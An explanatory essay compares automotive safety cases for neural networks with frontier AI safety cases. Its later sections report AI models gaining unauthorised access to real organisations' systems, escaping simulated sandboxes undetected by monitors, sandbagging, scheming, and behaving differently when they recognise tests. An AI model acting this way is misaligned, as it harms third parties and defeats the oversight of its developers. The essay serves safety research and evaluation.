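The patterns organise the argument by driving situation, but people can phrase a dangerous instruction in countless ways. "Go, the road is clear" is safe or dangerous depending on whether a child is in the road, which the car may be unable to tell at dusk. Defining the input space is already difficult for images of pedestrians, and the team would now also have to describe what passengers might say. The claim that SimLingo is sufficiently safe applies only in the simulator, where SimLingo relies on a camera and other road users behave randomly.

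Yu and colleagues also say the written explanations help passengers understand the car and feel safer. For a safety case, engineers would need evidence that an explanation matches what determined the car's action, because a model could describe a pedestrian correctly and still brake too late.

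## Which automotive ideas appear in frontier AI safety cases?

Researchers began publishing detailed proposals for frontier AI safety cases in 2024, the year ISO published ISO/PAS 8800. Like the car engineers, they wanted a structured argument about a neural network that nobody can fully specify or read. Both groups took most of their shared ideas from older safety engineering, but frontier researchers took two things from work on self-driving vehicles: reusable argument templates, and indicators for checking an argument after release. Their founding papers contain almost nothing from the standards and safety arguments for pedestrian detectors.

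### How safety cases reached frontier AI

In March 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, asked how a developer could justify the claim that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths. They described four kinds of argument and compared them to reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond:

- **Inability:** the robber is an infant. The AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
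- **Control:** the robber is in jail. The system could not cause one given the measures around it, such as monitoring.
- **Trustworthiness:** the robber does not steal. The system could cause one but reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** the head of the security service says the diamond is safe. A credible AI adviser judges that the system is safe.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models became more powerful. They rated sixteen example arguments on how soon developers could use them, how strong they could be, and how well they would work for very capable systems. No argument got the highest rating on all three. They rated the argument from dangerous-capability tests highly on the first two and poorly on the third, because a system that could do half of a large economy's mental work would probably have some dangerous capabilities.

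In October 2024, Buhl, Sett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI explained in *Safety cases for frontier AI* how companies and regulators could use safety cases. The developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and the board or a regulator decides. They thought developers could start at once with inability arguments. They acknowledged that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners consider them effective.

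The UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, made safety cases a research programme. In its 2024 post *Safety cases at AISI*, it wrote that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the day. Instead, it planned to write "sketches" that set out the argument and evidence for one safety method, even where researchers have to guess the results of future experiments. Its partners included two frontier developers and the research groups Apollo Research and Redwood Research.

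AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI then jointly produced a more detailed example, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which showed how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at AISI argued in *Safety Cases* (2025) that developers could use safety cases to support the safety commitments they had already made. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) cites all four of these papers, so by then frontier researchers had their own literature to build on.

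That literature still has large gaps. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post about the 2025 paper, that researchers did not yet know how to specify the top-level claim, which notation works best or how to quantify confidence. In a survey, *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, researchers in the field disagreed about whether safety cases would do much to make frontier AI safer.

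### What companies have promised and published

Companies have mostly published safety frameworks, which are plans for assessing and reducing severe risks from all their models. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a report by the evaluation organisation METR, twelve had done so by December 2025.

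A framework might require extra safeguards once a model can help someone build a biological weapon. A safety case concerns one model. Buhl and colleagues point out that it must show that the developer followed the framework and explain why doing so makes this model safe enough.

Only some frameworks mention safety cases. In 2024 AISI named two developers that had included them in their plans for highly capable models. Anthropic's sketch of its policies for AI Safety Level 4, one of the higher levels on its scale, included "affirmative cases". Google DeepMind listed as one level of protection a "safety case with red team validation", in which a team of attackers would test the case.

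Anthropic also published three sketches of parts of a Level 4 safety case in 2024. But in August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that frontier developers did not make safety cases for their models available to customers, who could use them to argue that their own products are under control.

### Cyberattacks and pedestrians, claim by claim

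Goemans and colleagues start from the claim that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They divide attacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones. Nobody can write tests for novel attacks in advance, so the developer promises to watch for them and withdraw the model if necessary.

For conventional attacks, the developer lists "risk models", each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical person who knows little about security, such as a data analyst, uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The AI model gives meaningful help, or "uplift", if it raises this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, someone with one to three years of professional experience.

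Evaluators cannot test the model on a real power grid, so they use capture-the-flag challenges, in which it has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. If the model scores below the apprentice's level, the developer concludes that it could not give the non-expert meaningful help in a real attack.

The table compares these steps with the 2017 safety case by Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann. It also includes a step Burton and colleagues added in 2019, the inference from test results to performance on the road.

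| Step | Help with cyberattacks | Pedestrian detection |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | The residual risk from the detector's functional insufficiencies is acceptable |
| Specific claim | The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to an apprentice's level | The detector locates people from a stated distance and misses no more than a stated share |
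| Coverage | The listed attacks include the easiest ways to cause serious harm | The team has defined the surroundings, and the training data reflect them |
| Measurement | The model scores below the apprentice's level on practice tasks | The detector finds enough of the people in the test images |
| From test to world | A model that fails the practice tasks would fail to help with a real attack | Results on the test images predict results on the road |
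| Test conditions | Evaluators brought out the model's full ability | Differences between the training computers and the car do no harm |
| After release | The developer watches for new attacks and can withdraw the model | The car checks that its surroundings still match the assumptions, and engineers retest each new version |

Both arguments are weakest in the step from test results to conclusions about the real world. Goemans and colleagues propose supporting that step with expert opinion and with experiments that measure how people at each skill level score on the practice tasks. They note that volunteers may be less motivated than real attackers.

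The coverage step has a similar weakness in automotive and frontier AI safety cases. Goemans and colleagues reason that a model that cannot help with the easiest attacks is unlikely to be dangerous in other areas. This assumes that the same attacks are easy for models and people. Willers and colleagues had warned that people can hardly predict which street scenes will be difficult for a network, and the same may be true of attacks.

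The most important difference is that a low score makes a pedestrian detector look less safe but a language model look safer. Engineers who give a detector badly prepared images notice a problem because it misses more pedestrians. A language model given poor instructions solves fewer tasks, so a developer that wants to release it has a reason to test it carelessly or to pick tasks it is bad at.

For this reason, Goemans and colleagues devote much of the argument to elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. Evaluators should try many prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and train it further on examples of solved tasks. Even then, a government with a private collection of software weaknesses might elicit more from the model than the evaluators did. The developer must also argue that the model is not "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly, a claim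 with no counterpart in the pedestrian argument. Goemans and colleagues treated sandbagging as hypothetical in 2024.

The pedestrian contract has places for a miss rate and a false alarm rate, whereas Goemans and colleagues chose a purely qualitative limit, "unacceptable" risk, because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a numerical limit reliably. Buhl and colleagues give an example of a numerical limit, a chance of less than one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a system meets this limit from operating experience alone would take 30 million years without such an event.

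The definition of uplift also leaves out the scale and frequency of attacks. If a model let a non-expert attack a hundred targets in the time one used to take, that would not count as uplift, because the person would not have moved to a higher skill level. Goemans and colleagues recognise this and call for a definition that covers both. Their template works only for models that fail the tasks, so the developer of a model that succeeds at them needs a different argument, such as one based on control.

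### What the founding texts cite

Citations are better evidence of influence than resemblance is, because two arguments can be similar without either having influenced the other. Five founding texts, the three papers from 2024 and AISI's two posts, provide a small sample to check for mentions of AMLAS, UL 4600, any work by Burton, ISO 21448 (SOTIF) or ISO/PAS 8800. For the papers, the check covers their complete reference lists. The posts have no reference lists, so the check covers their wording.

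| Text | Which of the five it mentions | Other sources on cars or autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, March 2024 | None | None |
| AISI, 2024 | None | Safety case templates for autonomous systems |
| Buhl and colleagues, October 2024 | UL 4600 | The same templates, a book by Koopman, and Waymo's account of its safety case |
| Goemans and colleagues, November 2024 | None | The same templates, and a paper on safety cases for autonomous cars |
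| Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, 2025 | None | Waymo's account of its safety case |

Only one of the five texts, by Buhl and colleagues, mentions any of the items, and the only one it mentions is UL 4600. It cites the standard twice, as an example of guidance that makes safety cases cheaper to write and as an example of guidelines for reviewers, but does not discuss what the standard requires. None of the five texts mentions AMLAS, Burton or SOTIF. The absence of ISO/PAS 8800 means little, because ISO published it after four of the five texts had appeared.

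The sample is small, and the papers in it are not independent, since Marie Buhl co-wrote three of them. Citations also don't show what people learn in conversation. Robin Bloomfield, the templates' first author, gave feedback on the paper by Goemans and colleagues.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), which covers frontier AI along with other systems, cites a 2020 publication by Burton. The citation supports the point that AI systems are gaining autonomy and is not connected with pedestrian detection.

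### An argument in place of a checklist

Frontier AI researchers and automotive engineers both took the safety case from older safety engineering, and neither group needed the other to find it. Clymer and colleagues introduce it as a method from six British industries. AISI quotes its definition from the Ministry of Defence's Standard 00-56, which is also the source of the definition in UL 4600, the autonomous vehicle standard.

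Buhl and colleagues' reasons for preferring an argument to specific rules also resemble those behind UL 4600. They write that experts do not know which specific rules would make a frontier model safe, that rules go out of date quickly, and that developers know more than regulators. They do not cite UL 4600 on this point, and they draw on a wide literature about regulation, so they probably reached the same conclusion independently in similar circumstances. They also suggest replacing arguments with rules for each generation of models once the frontier has moved past it and best practice is clear.

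*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that frontier AI has no equivalent of ISO 26262, so each developer has to decide for itself how much work is enough.

### Notation and hazard analysis

The diagrams in these safety cases are also inherited. Clymer and colleagues draw their arguments in GSN and say they are following UK standards. Goemans and colleagues use a simpler, related notation called Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE) so that readers new to such diagrams can understand them.

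In CAE, an argument by "substitution" replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. For example, "the model is bad at finding weaknesses in real systems" becomes "the model failed the practice tasks". A side-claim records the assumption that the tasks are realistic, so reviewers can challenge it. The assurance claim points that Burton and colleagues used in 2019 have much the same purpose. Both methods came from general safety engineering. For substitution, Goemans and colleagues cite a 2014 paper on building blocks for assurance cases.

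Frontier AI researchers drew on aviation for hazard analysis. Clymer and colleagues modelled their six-step procedure on Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, which lists the ways each part of a system can fail and the consequences of each failure. They cite a book on aircraft safety for this method. They also recommend a risk matrix from the International Civil Aviation Organization, with five levels of severity and five of probability. The matrix resembles the severity and exposure ratings in an ISO 26262 hazard analysis, but Clymer and colleagues do not cite that standard.

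Frontier researchers more often filled these structures with their own arguments. Car engineers had no use for an inability argument, which holds that a system is too weak to cause harm, because a detector that weak would also be useless. Control arguments resemble car engineers' proposals for monitors, such as the safety cage from the Swedish workshops, but Clymer and colleagues cite AI research for them, which suggests that AI researchers developed the idea independently.

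Automotive safety engineers took the concern about distribution shift from AI safety research. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann used it in their 2017 safety case, before Clymer and colleagues raised it.

### Reusable templates

The clearest case of borrowing is in how Goemans and colleagues structured their argument. They write that templates "developed primarily for autonomous transport vehicles" influenced it. Those templates come from *Safety case templates for autonomous systems*, which Bloomfield, Fletcher and others published in 2021. Bloomfield and Fletcher had also worked on the TIGARS study.

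A developer could replace the non-expert in the cyber template with a more skilled attacker, or critical infrastructure with an ordinary company, and keep the rest of the argument. The templates in AMLAS can be reused in the same way, but the cyber template did not come from them.

Goemans and colleagues warn that the wider safety case literature offers only a foundation and may not transfer well to frontier AI. For some purposes, AISI preferred detailed sketches to templates, because reviewers can find holes more easily in a specific argument, but it thought a mixture of the two would be best.

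### A stated context of use

Buhl and colleagues define a safety case's scope as the context in which it applies. They base this definition on one by Tim Kelly, who had worked with Kurd on criteria for neural networks. They cite a general handbook chapter on safety cases from 2017, so this idea too comes from older safety engineering.

The one trace of the car industry's vocabulary is in AISI's list of structured methods for AI safety, which includes "Observational Design Domains". This is probably a mistake for "operational design domains", the term for the roads, speeds and weather in which an automated driving function is designed to work.

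A frontier model's scope looks quite different from a car's. In the safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues, anyone with a free online account can use the model. The case allows for a year of expected improvements from better prompts and software tools, and for further training with up to a tenth of the original computing power. Beyond either limit, the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody can assess every risk scenario when use is this open. They suggest that developers of more capable models may have to write cases for particular applications, which is closer to what Borg and colleagues did when they restricted SMIRK to rural roads in clear weather.

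### Confidence and attempts to defeat the argument

Safety engineers have long worried that people who write a safety case look mainly for evidence that supports it. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave proposed "risk cases", which concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues adopt the idea directly and want outside experts to write a risk case against each frontier system, so that regulators can weigh it against the safety case, as in a trial.

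Goemans and colleagues attach defeaters to individual claims, such as the possibility that evaluators chose tasks the model was bad at. Their paper and the one by Buhl and colleagues both cite the 2021 templates for this idea. Bloomfield had also developed it with John Rushby in Assurance 2.0, a general method for safety arguments, so it isn't specific to vehicles. But it reached frontier AI at least partly through work on autonomous vehicles.

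Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a small part of the cyber argument with seven components. The top claim holds only if every component holds. If the components are independent and each has probability *p* of being true, the probability that all of them are true is *p*⁷. For 95% confidence in the top claim,

*p* = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993.

Each component therefore needs about 99.3% confidence. If each had only 95%, confidence in the top claim would fall to about 70%. With fifty components, each would need about 99.9%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can be that confident in claims that depend on future events. They add that an argument with several independent lines of support for the same claim might do better.

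Barrett and colleagues also tried using language models in place of a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. This makes the procedure easier to repeat and the reasoning easier to inspect than with human experts. But a repeatable estimate may still be wrong, especially if the models share blind spots. They concluded that the probabilities were hard to establish but that trying to estimate them could improve the argument. They recommend having people outside the company look for defeaters.

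### Updating after release

The practice of keeping a safety case current also came from older industries. Clymer and colleagues compare renewing an AI safety case to renewing certificates in the American nuclear industry. Buhl and colleagues cite both Kelly and Koopman for the principle that a safety case is a living document.

Buhl and colleagues took from Koopman the idea of tracking measurements tied to particular claims in a safety case, much like the safety performance indicators in UL 4600. For example, if a safety case assumes that a model refuses 99% of requests for help with an attack, the developer should measure the actual rate after release. They cite Koopman's 2022 book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* for this idea, not UL 4600.

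Goemans and colleagues require three things after release: monitoring for new kinds of attack, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. They name two defeaters, that harm could spread faster than the developer can respond and that a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. An operator of self-driving cars has the same commercial reasons but can recall its fleet. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can keep copying and running the model even if the safety case no longer holds.

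## Which automotive ideas did frontier AI developers leave out or replace?

Frontier AI researchers adopted the structured argument from safety engineering, but less of the work engineers do before writing one. Feakins and two colleagues at the University of York made this criticism in 2026, comparing frontier safety cases with safety engineering in general and using car standards as one example among several. A closer comparison with car practice suggests that some of the omissions are mistakes, while others follow from differences between a language model and a pedestrian detector.

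### The York critique

The York researchers' main objection is that the safety argument comes too late in development. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they "specifically focus on deployment decisions". In such a safety case, a model counts as safe because its developer tested the finished product and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines, according to Feakins and colleagues, are instead safe because engineers made careful choices throughout the design, and tests such as a simulated bird strike are only one step in the argument.

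Long before release, a frontier developer also decides which texts to leave out of the training data, how to train the model further, and whether to build a model whose reasoning people cannot read. Hilton and colleagues at AISI mention development, but the York researchers found little detail in their account. Hilton and colleagues also imply that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. The York researchers suggest that these arguments matter more for more capable systems, because a company that cannot see inside a powerful model depends more on working carefully.

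They also found a gap in the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. The template gives evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument for why the evidence supports it. Because the developer plans to watch for new kinds of attack, that argument would have to show that the developer would notice one in time.

Some of their other objections are weaker. They criticise the proposal to review a "risk case" alongside each safety case, because the UK Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases and because risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. But the ministry's decision does not show that a second argument, that the system is unsafe, would be useless. They also object to turning safety arguments into fixed rules, since a safety case should change with the system. Cars are a poor example of that principle, because ISO 26262 combines a safety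 case with tables of recommended methods.

The critique matters because frontier researchers justify safety cases by their use in other industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if none of the techniques behind safety cases carries over. Buhl and colleagues had already acknowledged that the evidence for it is thin.

Feakins and colleagues also drew an example argument in GSN. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The two hazardous events below it are that the model has capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and that it is deceptively aligned, meaning it behaves well during training while hiding different goals. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and after deployment, and every goal leads down to a piece of evidence.

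They work through the weapons example separately:

1. The training data contain dangerous material, and there is too much text for developers to remove all of it.
2. Developers therefore train the model on human ratings of its answers, so that it learns to refuse harmful requests. This method is imperfect.
3. They add deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers.
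4. Some risk remains. A named "risk owner" decides whether to accept it, along with side effects such as a model that flatters its users.

The example shows where development decisions would fit in a safety case, but not how much evidence is enough. Its evidence comes from published research rather than a particular model, and it sets no limit on acceptable risk. The York researchers also define a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, so a capability does not count as one.

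They call the work they criticise "immensely influential", praise the rigour of its tests and say those tests could form an important part of a fuller safety case. They accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering will be hard to apply to frontier AI, and that formal proof is probably unworkable for such complex networks. Developers already publish test results and system cards, which describe a model's risks and safeguards. These could supply a hazard log, the running record that engineers keep of each hazard and how they have dealt with it.

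### Do safety cases harm reasoning?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases, which he says have bad "epistemic effects" (*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt, 2025). He argues that researchers who must make the case that a model is safe will look for reasons to think so. Their employer will want the argument to look good, and will very likely go ahead even if nobody can write a convincing one.

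A risk report would instead collect the strongest evidence for and against danger. It would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and any risks that the evidence cannot rule out. Outside experts with no financial interest would review it, including anything the company removed before publication. The report would not have to state a level of risk.

Greenblatt considers the objection that emphasising risk reports over safety cases takes the burden of proof off developers. Evidence will be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for it. If a developer has to show that its model is safe, missing evidence is a reason to stop, but readers of a risk report may take the same gap as a lack of evidence for danger. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden, but expects that emphasising safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, which would not provoke strong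 action. A company could still include a safety case in its risk report, where reviewers could criticise it.

Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers have long had the same worry, which they call "paper safety". In their view, a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, so the objection applies to the frontier version and not to safety cases in general. Their reply addresses how people write the case but not the company's incentives. A car maker that ignores bad evidence may face a recall or a liability claim. Greenblatt predicts that an AI company with a poor safety case would face very few consequences.

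Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines the two forms. It lists limitations, as Greenblatt wanted, but its section on misalignment (goals or behaviour the developer did not intend) argues from eight numbered claims. One supporting claim is that the training processes were somewhat unlikely to have produced pervasive, undetected misalignment. This is the kind of argument from development that the York researchers had found missing.

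### Nine ideas compared

| Idea | In cars | Nearest equivalent in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity levels | An ASIL rates a hazardous event and sets how rigorous development must be | AI Safety Levels and Critical Capability Levels rate what a model can do and trigger safeguards |
| Hazard analysis | A systematic search for hazardous events | Expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting |
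| Operational design domain | Defined roads, speeds and weather | A stated scope, which may include anyone with an account |
| Triggering conditions | Circumstances such as low sun | Prompts and situations that lead to harmful behaviour |
| Data requirements | Data specified from the safety requirements | Filtering of some training data, and tests drawn from real use |
| Redundancy and safe states | A second sensor or monitor, and a way to stop | A second model as monitor, refusals and shutdown |
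| Field indicators | A measurement and threshold tied to one claim | Monitoring and reviews of incidents |
| Accepted residual risk | An acceptance criterion, and someone who accepts what remains | The developer's overall judgement |
| Independent assessment | More independent reviewers at higher ASILs | Outside tests on terms the developer has agreed |

### Integrity levels

Engineers assign an ASIL before they build a component, whereas Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels concern what a model turns out to be able to do. When a model reaches a level, the developer adds protections around it, such as stronger security or filters on its answers. Capability levels also have no direct counterpart to the ASIL ratings for how often a dangerous situation arises and whether a driver could control it.

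A shared scale would let outsiders compare AI developers. ASIL D means the same thing at every automotive supplier, but each AI developer writes its own levels under a voluntary commitment. Feakins and colleagues recommend industry standards for the individual hazards within these levels. Such standards could also apply during development, requiring a company that expects to build a dangerous model to follow stricter practices from the start.

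The ASIL calculation would transfer badly to frontier AI. Its top severity rating covers life-threatening or fatal injuries, so one death and a million deaths would get the same rating. Exposure is hard to estimate for a model that people use for almost anything. Nobody knows which development methods would be good enough at each level, an objection Adler and Klaes raised about much simpler networks. The York researchers themselves mention long-standing doubts about integrity levels. Common thresholds would therefore be more useful than the ASIL formula.

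### Hazard analysis and STPA

Frontier AI companies identify threats informally. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that their safety frameworks mention expert workshops and forecasting but don't describe any systematic method. Anthropic's risk report includes the claim that "threat modeling is sufficient". To support such a claim, a company needs some reason to believe its experts have not overlooked a serious threat.

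Mylius applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method from the ISO/PAS 8800 draft, to a published safety case sketch. In the sketch, a company uses an AI agent for its own research but does not know whether to trust it. The agent might send confidential code outside the company. Mylius listed six kinds of loss and 18 hazards, and analyzed one of each in detail.

For each action that controls part of the system, the analyst asks what would happen if nobody took it, or if someone took it wrongly, at the wrong time or for the wrong length of time. Shutting the agent down is one such action. Staff might delay the shutdown because they are under pressure to finish important research, and the security team might lack the authority to overrule the research managers. In another scenario, a software bug makes a safety function fail, and no check reveals the failure.

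Mylius concluded that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, including human and organisational ones. The evidence is limited because the original sketch was never meant to be exhaustive and no other team analysed the same case with a different method. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might find the same causes. The demonstration also includes no estimate of how likely each scenario is.

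The effort STPA requires appears manageable. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of an online service. They found defects that, had they been discovered early, would probably not have gone on to cause at least four major incidents.

The case against copying automotive hazard analysis is that the analysis starts from a known function. Engineers know what an emergency brake should do, so they can ask how it might do something else. A general-purpose model has no complete list of functions. Feakins and colleagues raise the related question of whether a slightly wrong learned goal becomes a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and of who decides.

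STPA avoids part of this problem because analysts can use it to study the people and software around a model without explaining how the model works. This makes it useful for questions about monitoring and shutdown, but less useful for finding out whether a model could design a weapon.

### Open-ended use and deliberate misuse

A narrow operational design domain makes evidence easier to collect, as it did for SMIRK. A frontier developer could likewise first release a powerful model for a few jobs, with known users and limited tools, then widen access as evidence accumulated.

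A language model cannot measure what a user intends the way a car can measure how dark it is. The same question about a virus may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. Customers also pay for a general-purpose model because it can handle jobs that nobody listed in advance.

The idea transfers better to agents working on a company's own computers, where the developer controls the tools and the network. Even there, someone has to check that the limits hold. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In automotive terms, the models had left their design domain without anyone noticing.

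Triggering conditions also have a close counterpart. Anthropic claims in its risk report that little harm should be expected from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. This resembles the unknown hazardous scenarios of ISO 21448, although the resemblance alone does not show that Anthropic borrowed the idea. A developer could search for such contexts, record them and estimate how often users will meet them, as car engineers do for triggering conditions.

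How often a condition occurs matters much less when somebody is looking for it. Cars encounter low sun by chance, but people deliberately search for "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safety rules. If one prompt in 10,000 works, an ordinary user may never write one, but someone who tries 30,000 independent prompts has a 95% chance of finding one and can then reuse it or share it.

The UK government reported that AISI's testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they tested, but that the time they needed to find a general-purpose jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. For these safeguards, an attacker's effort is a more useful measure than a failure rate per hour of normal use. Safety engineering offers limited help because safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, as Feakins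 and colleagues note.

### Data requirements

Frontier developers could adopt some of the discipline that ISO/PAS 8800 applies to data. They could state which material a model should not learn from, check how well their filters remove it, and test whether the trained model lacks the corresponding ability. Feakins and colleagues say that frontier safety cases neglect some development steps, including changes to training data.

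The rest of the idea depends on knowing what the data should cover. A team can list the poses and light levels that matter for a pedestrian detector, but nobody can list everything people might ask a general-purpose model. The aims also differ, because car engineers add data to improve the detector, whereas a frontier developer may want to remove an ability that the model could learn by combining information from many harmless texts.

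The requirement that test data represent real use transfers more easily. OpenAI has acknowledged that traditional evaluations favour situations in which developers already expect bad behaviour, so they reveal less about how common that behaviour is in normal use. Before releasing a model, OpenAI therefore takes recent conversations with users, removes identifying details and simulates how the new model would behave in the same circumstances. This is frontier AI's closest equivalent to recordings from ordinary roads. However, old conversations may not include things people will try only once a more capable model exists.

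### Models that recognise tests

A frontier model can infer from the wording or setting that it is being tested and change its behaviour as a result. A pedestrian detector does not do this. It may do worse on real images than on simulated ones, but engineers can investigate that difference by comparing the two.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test for behaviour its developers do not want. The model may not have believed this or acted on it, but a safety case would have to show that considering the possibility did not affect its behaviour.

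Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure. By the 3/*n* rule, the upper limit on its failure rate is about one in 1,000. If the model suspected it was being tested in 96% of them, only 120 results show how it behaves without that suspicion, and the limit based on those alone is one in 40. Running more tests of the same kind would lower this limit only slowly, and the few that did not arouse suspicion might be unusual in other ways.

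Researchers disagree about how much test recognition changes behaviour:

- According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's analysis connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. The figure for three earlier models was 32 to 36%. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect.
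- In a quick and tentative experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of one task. When the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, it fell only from 57% to 53%.
- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study for OpenAI, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect. Telling it what the test was for did, and a wrong description shifted the results in the opposite direction from a correct one.

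A test score may therefore be too favourable or too harsh, and developers cannot correct it with one fixed margin. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, adds that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it was being tested that the results would not be reliable.

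Failures in tests still count as evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which a model under test at AISI tried to attack real people's software. In repeat experiments, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. But a safety case depends mainly on good results, which are less reliable when a model can recognise tests.

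### Redundancy, safe states and field indicators

AI developers often use one frontier model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. In the scheme that Mylius analysed, one of the monitors is a second copy of the agent it watches. Two models with similar training may miss the same things, as Gottschalk and colleagues found for vision networks, so a safety case should include a measured rate of shared errors.

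Engineers who build redundancy into a car assume that failures happen by accident. A capable model might act in ways that its monitor is unlikely to notice, so shared errors could become more common when they mattered most. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the AISI report behind the December findings, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

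凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, describes an experiment in which AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of all runs, and the monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated steps.

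The automotive idea of a safe state transfers in part. A chatbot can refuse a request, and a company can suspend an agent, but stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. After several incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of a new long-running model and rebuilt its safeguards in layers, including monitoring of whole sequences of actions. Developers should plan such responses in advance, as car engineers do.

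The omission of field indicators is the hardest to defend. Buhl and colleagues had already proposed tying measurements to particular claims, and AI companies have far more complete records than car makers because they can store whole transcripts. When Anthropic investigated the four intrusions, it first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group that should have been included. It later searched about 481 million and found no other cases as serious. One of the intrusions happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't identify it until August. A simple indicator, the number of supposedly closed tests that contacted an outside address, could have disproved the claim of isolation much earlier.

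In a related practice, OpenAI turned observed failures into new tests, and found that improving a model's results on them made it behave more safely in real use.

Other claims have no such indicator. A car that fails to detect a child at first often detects the child a moment later, but a developer may never learn whether an answer about chemistry helped someone make a weapon. The most serious harms should also be too rare to count, so developers would need to measure earlier signs, such as attempts to bypass the safeguards.

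### Who accepts the remaining risk?

Feakins and colleagues want developers to record what they did about each risk and name the person or body that accepts whatever risk remains. They cite a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, who used deliberative alignment to cut the rate of scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims) from over 10% to under 1%. A developer that releases the model accepts the remaining risk in practice, whether or not anyone writes this down. Naming an owner takes little effort and would at least make clear whom to ask about that risk.

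Under British safety law, an owner may stop reducing a risk once it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The York researchers suggest this rule for frontier AI, although they note that the severity of an existential catastrophe appears to be infinite.

The rule does not solve that problem, because if severity is infinite, any reduction in probability is worth any cost and no measure is disproportionate. An owner can use the rule only after giving the catastrophe a finite value, such as a number of lives, and people disagree widely about the right value.

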